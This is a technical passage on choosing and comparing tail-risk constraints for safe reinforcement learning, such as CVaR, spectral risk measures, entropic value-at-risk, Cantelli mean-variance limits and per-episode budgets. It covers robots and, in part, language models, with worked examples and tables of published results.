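The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR at 99% confidence with expected shortfall at 97.5%, a tail level of 0.025. For a normally distributed loss with mean zero, the old measure equals 2.33 standard deviations and the new one 2.34, so the change of measure alone would have made almost no difference to banks with such losses.

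The match between expected shortfall at 0.025 and VaR at 0.01 depends on losses being normally distributed. For a Pareto loss with index 3, the expected shortfall is about 11% higher than the VaR, and with index 1.2 it is 2.8 times as large. It can also be lower, as with a loss of 100 that occurs with probability 1.5%, which has a VaR of 100 at 0.01 and an expected shortfall of 60 at 0.025.

A robot designer has little reason to copy the number 0.025. It preserves the severity of an older rule, which is no guide to how much harm is acceptable. Bank regulators fix alpha and require a bank to hold more capital when its expected shortfall rises, whereas a constrained policy has to stay below a fixed d. Banks also get tail data more easily, since 2.5% of a year's trading days is about six days. At d = 25, a tail level of 0.025 would permit about 62 losses of 10,000 each in a million episodes.

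### Leaving the level open

Training one policy for many values of alpha avoids committing to a single one. Tang and colleagues draw alpha uniformly between 0.01 and 1 at the start of each training episode and give it to the network as an extra input. After training, the same policy drives the car more cautiously when the operator enters a smaller alpha. Uniform sampling gives the policy little training at small values, though. Only about 50 of 5,000 training episodes would have had an alpha below 0.02.

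Liu and colleagues did the same for language models and compared ways of supplying alpha. Changing the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing the desired level into the prompt. In this method, a small network turns alpha into weights that mix several learned adjustments to the original parameters.

They also prove that if the model comes within ε of the best possible CVaR at every trained level, its error at any level in between is at most ε plus an amount proportional to the widest gap between trained levels. Small levels probably need closer spacing, because the CVaR of a fixed policy changes with alpha at a rate of (CVaR − VaR)/α. This rate becomes very large as alpha shrinks if the policy's losses are concentrated deep in the tail.

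These methods let an operator compare several levels before choosing one. Entering a small alpha makes the policy more cautious but does not guarantee any particular d.

Tang and colleagues left automatic selection of alpha to future research. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tried it on a four-legged robot. They argue that any level fixed in advance is likely to be wrong because the designer doesn't know the terrain. They train several walking policies at different tail levels, each under a CVaR constraint on return, and let the robot try them during deployment. After each trial, a selection rule picks the policy with the highest sum of average return so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus keeps the rule from dropping a policy after one unlucky run. On unfamiliar terrain, the rule found the best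 policy within two minutes.

"Best" here means the highest average return. Two minutes of walking will almost never include an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes, so the rule may well select a policy with a worse tail if that policy walks better on average. Zeng and Dixit mainly want protection against differences between the simulator and reality, and a large alpha can be reasonable for that purpose. They use 0.25 in their training comparison, and a CVaR limit at that level also protects the average when bad outcomes are up to four times as likely as in the simulator. However, their method keeps changing the required return as the policy improves, so it doesn't guarantee a fixed level of protection.

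An operator's tolerance may also change while a system is running. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) considers a sequence of tail levels and measures its variation as the sum of the absolute changes, so going from 0.1 to 0.05 and back counts as 0.1. The sequence is an input to the problem, so someone still has to choose each level.

A designer can also start with a mild constraint and tighten it, either by lowering alpha, as Greenberg and colleagues do, or by lowering d. Hoang and colleagues first train a policy with a limit of 28 on average cost, then improve it with a limit of 18. They explain that a robot under a strict limit from the start may explore too little to find episodes with a high reward. The looser limit produces more unsafe episodes, but also more safe episodes with a high reward, which the second stage can imitate. At a fixed alpha, lowering d from 28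 to 18 reduces the product αd by 36%. Lowering alpha from 0.5 to 0.1 at a fixed d would reduce it by 80%.

Gradual tightening helps a designer reach a strict constraint, but the final values still determine how much protection it gives. Tightening can fail if the first stage goes badly. When Hoang and colleagues started from six random policies, one run never reached a high reward.

### Which part is a judgement

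Once the operator has specified L, q and the number of episodes, engineers can calculate the largest safe product αd. They can also estimate how much a smaller alpha would reduce return, whether any useful policy can meet the limit, and whether they have enough data to check it. Experiments cannot determine how often a serious injury is acceptable, or how much extra performance would justify a higher risk.

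Part of that judgement is made before anyone chooses alpha, because the loss L has to be on the same scale as d. If d counts unsafe steps, someone has to decide how many unsafe steps a broken arm or a death counts as. If that number is set ten times too low, the permitted alpha is ten times smaller for the same q, but each recorded injury also counts for a tenth of what it should in the constraint.

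Liu and colleagues doubt that one alpha can suit every application and user. They suggest a small alpha for uses such as medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful. This ordering is sensible, but it doesn't give a value of alpha for any of these uses.

Letting the user set alpha is also a problem when the harm would fall on someone else. A driver in a hurry has a reason to choose a larger, riskier alpha, even though pedestrians have no say in the choice. A developer or regulator could cap alpha at qL/d, based on the harm that others can be expected to accept, and let users choose only smaller values. For a loss of 10,000 with a probability of one in a million and a limit of 25, the cap is again 0.0004, well below the smallest alpha at which Tang and colleagues trained their car.

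## Which other constraints limit the deeper tail, and what do they cost?

A designer can limit the deeper tail by adding CVaR limits at smaller tail levels, limiting the variance of cost as well as its mean, using a measure based on the exponential of cost, or requiring every episode to stay within the limit. Each constraint can reject Policy B, which loses 1,250,000 in one episode out of a million, and still accept Policy A, which loses 25 in one out of 20. These constraints usually lower the return, and they rule out some useful policies.

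The table compares the constraints at alpha = 0.05 with a limit of 25. The last column shows how much each constraint restricts a harmless policy, measured as the highest mean cost allowed if the policy's costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B | Largest one-in-a-million loss allowed | Highest mean, normal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 25 | 25 | 1,250,000 | 18.8 |
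| CVaR, plus a limit of 100 on CVaR at 0.0001 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 12,500 | 10,000 | 18.8 |
| Power-weighted spectral measure | 16 | 25 | 1,250,000 | 19.4 |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | 25 | 5,450 | 5,700 | 11.9 |
| Entropic value-at-risk | 25 | 323,000 | 97 | 17.7 |
| Every episode | 25 | 1,250,000 | 25 | none |

### Several CVaR limits at once

Burzoni and colleagues propose a limit for every tail level. In terms of the tail share β, the requirement is

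> CVaR_β(C) ≤ g(β) for every β,

where g is a profile that the designer chooses. Their risk measure, adjusted expected shortfall, is the largest value of CVaR_β(C) − g(β), so the policy passes if this is zero or less. A profile with steps gives a short list of limits, such as 25 at β = 0.05 and 100 at β = 0.0001. Policy A then scores 0. Policy B scores 12,400, because its CVaR at 0.0001 is 12,500.

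A CVaR limit of 25 at 0.05 already implies a limit of 12,500 at 0.0001, so an added limit at 0.0001 has an effect only if it is lower than that. Lowering it to 100 reduces the permitted probability of a very large cost t from 1.25/t to 0.01/t. This is still proportional to 1/t, as it is for any finite list of levels. Setting a limit g(β) at every level β can make the permitted probability fall faster. If g(β) = d·√(α/β), the probability of a cost of t or more is at most α(d/t)². With α = 0.05 and d = 25, that is about one in 3.2 million for a cost of 10,000, compared with one in 8,000 under the single CVaR limit.

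Someone still has to choose the profile. Burzoni and colleagues suggest that regulators set the limits as fractions of a firm's available capital, with separate limits for events expected once in a hundred, a thousand or a hundred thousand times. The limits could also be the CVaRs of a benchmark loss. For example, a designer could require a robot's CVaR at every level to be no higher than that of a careful human operator. This requirement is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance, which is weaker than the first-order dominance that Chittepu and colleagues use in their language-model method.

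*Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the idea from CVaR to other families of measures. With VaR instead of CVaR, the profile becomes a list of loss sizes, each with the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. An operator who has already written down such tolerances could use them directly.

Burzoni and colleagues tried a two-level version on daily returns of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices from January 1999 to June 2020. They took the larger of the CVaR at 0.05 and the CVaR at 0.01 minus 0.01. The result was about equal to the ordinary CVaR for most of the period but visibly higher in the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and early 2020, the periods the extra limit was meant for. However, the estimates depend on a fitted time-series model, and the tests only measured risk, without training a policy.

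The Lagrangian method would need one threshold η and one multiplier λ per level. An excess over the threshold at level 0.0001 would be multiplied by 10,000λ, compared with 20λ at 0.05, so one rare episode could dominate an update. SDAC, the trust-region method of Kim and colleagues, partly addresses this. When it has to correct several violated constraints, it trims each one to the size of the permitted step, so that a constraint with a steep gradient doesn't overwhelm the others. However, the constraints in its tests apply to different quantities, not to several tail levels of one cost. Data would also still be scarce, since a batch needs 10,000 episodes to contain, on average, one from the worst 0.0001.

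### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure averages all the quantiles of cost, with weights that never fall as cost rises:

> ∫ F⁻¹(u)·w(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weights are non-negative and integrate to 1. For CVaR they are 0 up to 1 − α and 1/α above it. A weight function with several steps is a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. For example, weighting CVaR at 0.05 and CVaR at 0.0001 equally gives 25 for A and about 6,260 for B.

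Smoothly rising weights do not necessarily help as much. A common choice, Pow, has

> w(u) = u^(1/α − 1)/α.

At α = 0.05 the weight w(u) is 20u¹⁹, and the measure equals the expected cost of the worst of 20 episodes. Policy A scores 16 and B scores 25, so Pow ranks them correctly, but B still meets a limit of 25. Whatever the shape of the weights, a very rare loss L with probability p contributes about w(1)·p·L, where w(1) is the weight at the very top. Here w(1) is 20, the same as for CVaR.

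The weights have to grow without bound to do better than 1/t. With w(u) = 1/(2√(1 − u)), a policy that loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise scores L·√p. A scores 5.6 and B scores 1,250. A limit of 25 allows a one-in-a-million loss of at most 25,000.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, train policies under such constraints. Their algorithm, SRCPO, replaces the weight function with one that has a finite number of steps. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then applies with one threshold per step, and two searches run together:

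1. For given thresholds, the constraint is a limit on the average of a fixed function of total cost. SRCPO trains a policy for it by policy gradient, with the accumulated cost as part of the state.
2. A sampler proposes thresholds and gradually favours those whose policies earn the most reward after a penalty for violations.

With finite numbers of states, actions and candidate thresholds, and at least one policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, both searches converge to a global optimum. Earlier methods for CVaR constraints guaranteed only a local one. But the replacement of the weight function introduces an error of up to

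> Cmax·w(1) / ((1 − γ)·M),

where M is the number of steps and Cmax the highest cost per time step. If w(1) is infinite, the bound is too, so the weights that limit rare losses best are the ones for which this guarantee is worth least.

The main experiments used a CVaR constraint at a tail level of 0.25 on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and two legged robots, with five training runs per method. SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that kept cost within the limits. The quantile version of WCSAC earned more on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limits. Kim and colleagues attribute the violations to averaging CVaR over states, which understates the CVaR of the whole episode. For a fair comparison, they removed the accumulated cost from SRCPO's policy and critic inputs, although the proof depends on it.

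A smaller study by Kim and colleagues compared CVaR on a navigation task with Pow and a third measure, Wang, which also puts more weight on higher quantiles. They chose tail levels that gave the three policies similar average costs, then ran 500 episodes. The CVaR policy had the widest gap between the median and the 99th percentile of cost. This is direct evidence that putting more weight on higher quantiles compresses the tail, but only about five episodes lie beyond the 99th percentile, and the study does not measure rarer losses.

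Results for language models are mixed. Besides their CVaR version, Chittepu and colleagues trained versions with other weight functions and compared each with Safe RLHF on spectral risk, computed with that version's own weights. The exponential version improved on Safe RLHF by about two standard deviations across runs, the power version by about one, and the linear version, with weights 2u, not at all. The linear weights never exceed 2, so they give a very rare loss no more weight than CVaR at alpha = 0.5 does.

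### Entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced, uses the average of an exponential of cost:

> EVaR_α(C) = min over t > 0 of (1/t)·ln( E[e^(tC)] / α ).

Strictly, the minimum may be approached only as t goes to zero or infinity. EVaR equals the mean at alpha = 1. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) places EVaR between CVaR and the worst possible cost at every alpha, so a policy that meets an EVaR limit also meets the same limit on CVaR. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) recommends using this fact as a conservative certificate.

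Its dual form explains why it treats B so differently:

> EVaR_α(C) = max of the average cost under Q, over all Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ −ln α.

P is the modelled distribution, Q is an altered one, and KL(Q, P) is their relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from P. For CVaR, an imagined adversary who chooses Q can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. For EVaR, the adversary must instead keep KL(Q, P) at or below −ln α, or about 3.0 at α = 0.05, but can use all of that allowance on one outcome.

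For Policy A, making the loss certain costs exactly ln(1/0.05), the whole budget, so EVaR is 25. For Policy B, the adversary can raise the disaster's probability q until

> q·ln(q/0.000001) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.999999) = 3.0.

The solution is q = 0.258, and 0.258 × 1,250,000 is about 323,000. CVaR's adversary could raise the same probability to at most 20 in a million.

Under an EVaR limit of 25, the largest permitted loss is 47 at a probability of one in a thousand, 97 at one in a million and 150 at one in a billion. This maximum grows roughly with the logarithm of the rarity, so an optimiser gains almost nothing by making a loss rarer. Yet for normally distributed costs, EVaR is only slightly stricter than CVaR. It requires the mean to be at least 2.45 standard deviations below d, while CVaR requires 2.06.

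Heavy tails can make an EVaR constraint impossible to satisfy. EVaR is finite only if E[e^(tC)] is finite for some positive t, which requires the probability of large costs to fall at least exponentially. For a Pareto distribution, EVaR is infinite at every alpha below 1, even if the losses are tiny in practice. A ceiling on cost makes EVaR finite but can leave the constraint extremely strict. If cost can't exceed 1,000, as in the locomotion benchmarks, an EVaR limit of 25 requires the probability of a full-cost episode to be less than one in 10⁵⁰, which is too small for any test to confirm.

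Training is easier than with CVaR in one respect. For a fixed t, EVaR_α(C) ≤ d holds if

> E[e^(tC)] ≤ α·e^(td).

Since e^(t(c + C′)) = e^(tc) · e^(tC′), the left side follows a step-by-step recursion that doesn't require tracking the cost so far, at least without discounting. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses these exponential averages as a substitute for harder VaR and CVaR problems. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes and have such a recursion are these averages and their extremes, the mean and the worst case. If t is left free, the adversary's budget spans all steps and states, and the problem is hard again.

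Sampling is the harder part because, at t = 0.2, an episode with a cost of 60 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a cost of 20, so a single episode can determine an update. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) trains policies under a constraint on the exponential average, but to guard against uncertainty in the model rather than bad luck in individual episodes. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* calls EVaR "under-explored in sequential decision-making contexts", and the case for using it to limit robot costs is mainly mathematical.

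### Limiting the mean and the variance

Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a variable exceeds its mean by a given amount, using only its standard deviation σ. Tangri and Calliess build their method, Canary, on it. The aim is a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ α, which is certain to hold if the mean μ is at most d and

> (1/α − 1)·σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

Rearranged, the condition is

> μ + σ·√((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

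WCSAC's formula for normally distributed costs has the same form but multiplies σ by 2.06 instead of 4.36 at α = 0.05. With the larger multiple, the left side equals the highest CVaR possible for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Policy A reaches this maximum, with 1.25 + 4.36 × 5.45 = 25. Policy B has a standard deviation of 1,250, which makes its left side 5,450.

Canary needs the averages of C and C², and it gets both from per-step costs. A step with cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc, where y is the cost accumulated so far, so Canary uses that amount as a second per-step cost and includes y in the state. Each trust-region update then follows an order of priority. If no policy in the trust region has a low enough mean cost, the update reduces the mean. If the mean limit can be met but the Cantelli condition can't, the update reduces the violation of that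 condition. Otherwise, it optimizes reward.

Tangri and Calliess compare the noise in estimates from a batch of N episodes, measured as variance relative to the squared signal. This noise scales as 1/(αN) for CVaR and is about 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition, where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If half of all episodes have some cost, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the CVaR estimate 100 times noisier by this measure but doesn't change the noise for the Cantelli condition. Measurements on one of their tasks followed this pattern.

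The result applies to lowering alpha while the policy's costs stay fixed. It does not extend to rarer disasters. For Policy B, f is one in a million. Giving B a routine cost of 1 in all its other episodes would raise f to 1, but the disaster would still supply nearly all of the variance, and the theorem's assumptions exclude such an imbalance. The estimate from a batch of 1,000 episodes would be as noisy as before.

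Canary was tested on three tasks with alpha = 0.02 and 30 training runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited energy budget. In PointGoal, a robot has to avoid hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO and CPPO constrain CVaR, CPO counts episodes over the limit, and PPO has no constraint. Each table cell gives the average probability of exceeding the limit, the share of runs in which that probability was at most 2%, and the return, all over the second half of training.

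| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |

Canary was the most reliable method on two tasks and tied with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal. It lost 94% of the unconstrained return on EcoAnt and PointGoal and a third on IcyLake. Much of this loss comes with any strict limit, since CVaR-CPO also lost about 90% on EcoAnt and PointGoal. On IcyLake, however, CVaR-CPO lost only 7%, and its average violation probability was right at the threshold.

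Most of the trained policies did not meet the Cantelli condition. At alpha = 0.02, it requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and every run on both tasks violated the condition. The probability of exceeding the limit was still low because the inequality is so conservative, but the bound on much larger losses applies only to policies that satisfy the condition. Canary's worst-case bound on violations during training doesn't help either, because it becomes infinite without discounting and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

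The same distances show how poorly a normal distribution fits the tail. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the limit would be around one in a billion at 6.1 standard deviations and a few in ten million at 5.0. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. The experiments do not show by how much costs exceeded the limit, so we cannot tell from them whether Canary shortened the deeper tail.

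### A limit for every episode

The strictest constraint requires C ≤ d with probability one. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, aims to meet it with the budget-as-state scheme that Tetteh and Fleming tested. This scheme replaces the reward with a penalty once the robot has exceeded its budget.

Policy A passes because it never exceeds 25. Policy B fails, as does any policy that can exceed the limit, however rarely. In principle, an infinite penalty would enforce this, but a finite one does not. With a penalty of 1,000 per step and a disaster that leaves 500 steps over budget, B's expected penalty is 0.5, so one extra unit of reward would outweigh it. The penalty also depends on the number of steps over budget, not the size of the excess. If it applies only to steps that *begin* with a negative budget, as Tetteh and Fleming write it, a catastrophe that ends the episode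 at once carries no penalty.

Random dynamics can make the requirement impossible to meet. It is feasible if the robot can always reach a cost-free state before the budget runs out, for example by braking. But if its motors have normally distributed errors, or a gust can push it into a hazard and hold it there, every policy that does the task may have some tiny probability of exceeding 25. In that case, no policy meets the requirement, except perhaps one that avoids the task. Training doesn't reveal this, because it still settles on the best balance of reward and penalty, which may be a robot that does nothing. We can't tell from Tetteh and Fleming's failed budget-as-state runs whether the requirement was impossible or the learning was poor.

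### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a deep CVaR without observing it. One fits a generalised Pareto distribution to costs above a high threshold v and extends the curve. If a fraction p of episodes exceeds v, the scale is s and the tail index is ζ (larger means fatter), then

> VaR_β = v + (s/ζ)·((p/β)^ζ − 1) and CVaR_β = (VaR_β + s − ζv)/(1 − ζ),

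for β below p and ζ between 0 and 1. The constraint is then an ordinary CVaR limit at a deep level, computed from the fit. The result depends heavily on the tail index, which the designer has to estimate from few episodes.

Suppose 5% of episodes cost more than 25, and the tail fitted above that threshold has a scale of 10. The estimated CVaR at 0.0001 is 132 if the tail index is 0.1 and about 900 if it is 0.5. With 100 episodes above the threshold and a true index of 0.3, the standard error of the index is about 0.13, so the data can hardly distinguish the two. Whether the policy is judged to meet a limit of 200 would therefore depend on chance.

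Extrapolation also assumes that disasters are larger versions of ordinary failures. That may hold for a robot that sometimes stays in a hazard for 30 steps and occasionally for 300. But Policy B has no moderate losses, so its ordinary episodes provide no basis for estimating its disasters.

### When the disaster is missing from the data

The values for Policy B above use its true distribution, but almost every training batch lacks the disaster. In those batches, B's estimated mean, variance, CVaR at every level, EVaR and highest cost are all zero, so every one of these constraints ranks B as safer than A. When a batch of 1,000 episodes does contain the disaster, the estimates jump to 25,000 for CVaR at 0.05, about 173,000 for the Cantelli expression and about 667,000 for EVaR. A stricter constraint therefore produces a larger estimate once the disaster has occurred, but it gives no earlier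 warning.

EVaR also cannot account for a disaster that the model omits. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this its "blind spot", because the loss from an outcome with a modelled probability of zero has no effect, whatever alpha is. The paper proposes a counterpart that measures the distance between outcomes, which allows probability to move to an outcome the model excludes, but someone still has to include that outcome in the list of possible outcomes.

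If a designer does include the disaster with a guessed probability, a guess that is too low does less damage under an EVaR limit than under a CVaR or Cantelli limit. If B's disaster is ten times as likely as modelled, B's true CVaR is ten times the modelled value, its Cantelli value is about three times as high, and its EVaR is only 22% higher.

Useful work may also carry an unavoidable risk. The last column of the table gives the lowest limit at alpha = 0.05 that still permits a one-in-a-thousand accident with a cost of 1,000.

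| Constraint | What it limits | What it assumes | What it costs | Lowest workable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.05 | probability times size of a rare loss | non-negative costs | little beyond a mean limit if tails are thin | 20 |
| Added CVaR limits | the same product, more tightly at each deeper level | enough data at the deepest level | very large batches or a reliable model | 20, plus 1,000 at level 0.0001 |
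| Spectral measure | the same product, unless weights grow without bound | a weight function that fits the harm | several thresholds to search over | about 20 for Pow |
| Mean and variance | probability times the square of the size | finite variance, which the data reveal | much return, even for policies with thin tails | 139 |
| EVaR | size, up to roughly the logarithm of rarity | exponentially thin tails or a cost ceiling | any policy with a heavy tail | 534 |
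| Every episode | the largest possible cost | a way to stay within budget whatever happens | often the task itself | 1,000 |
| Extreme-value fit with a CVaR limit | the estimated average deep in the tail | disasters that continue the pattern of milder failures | verdicts that a few episodes can reverse | depends on the fit |
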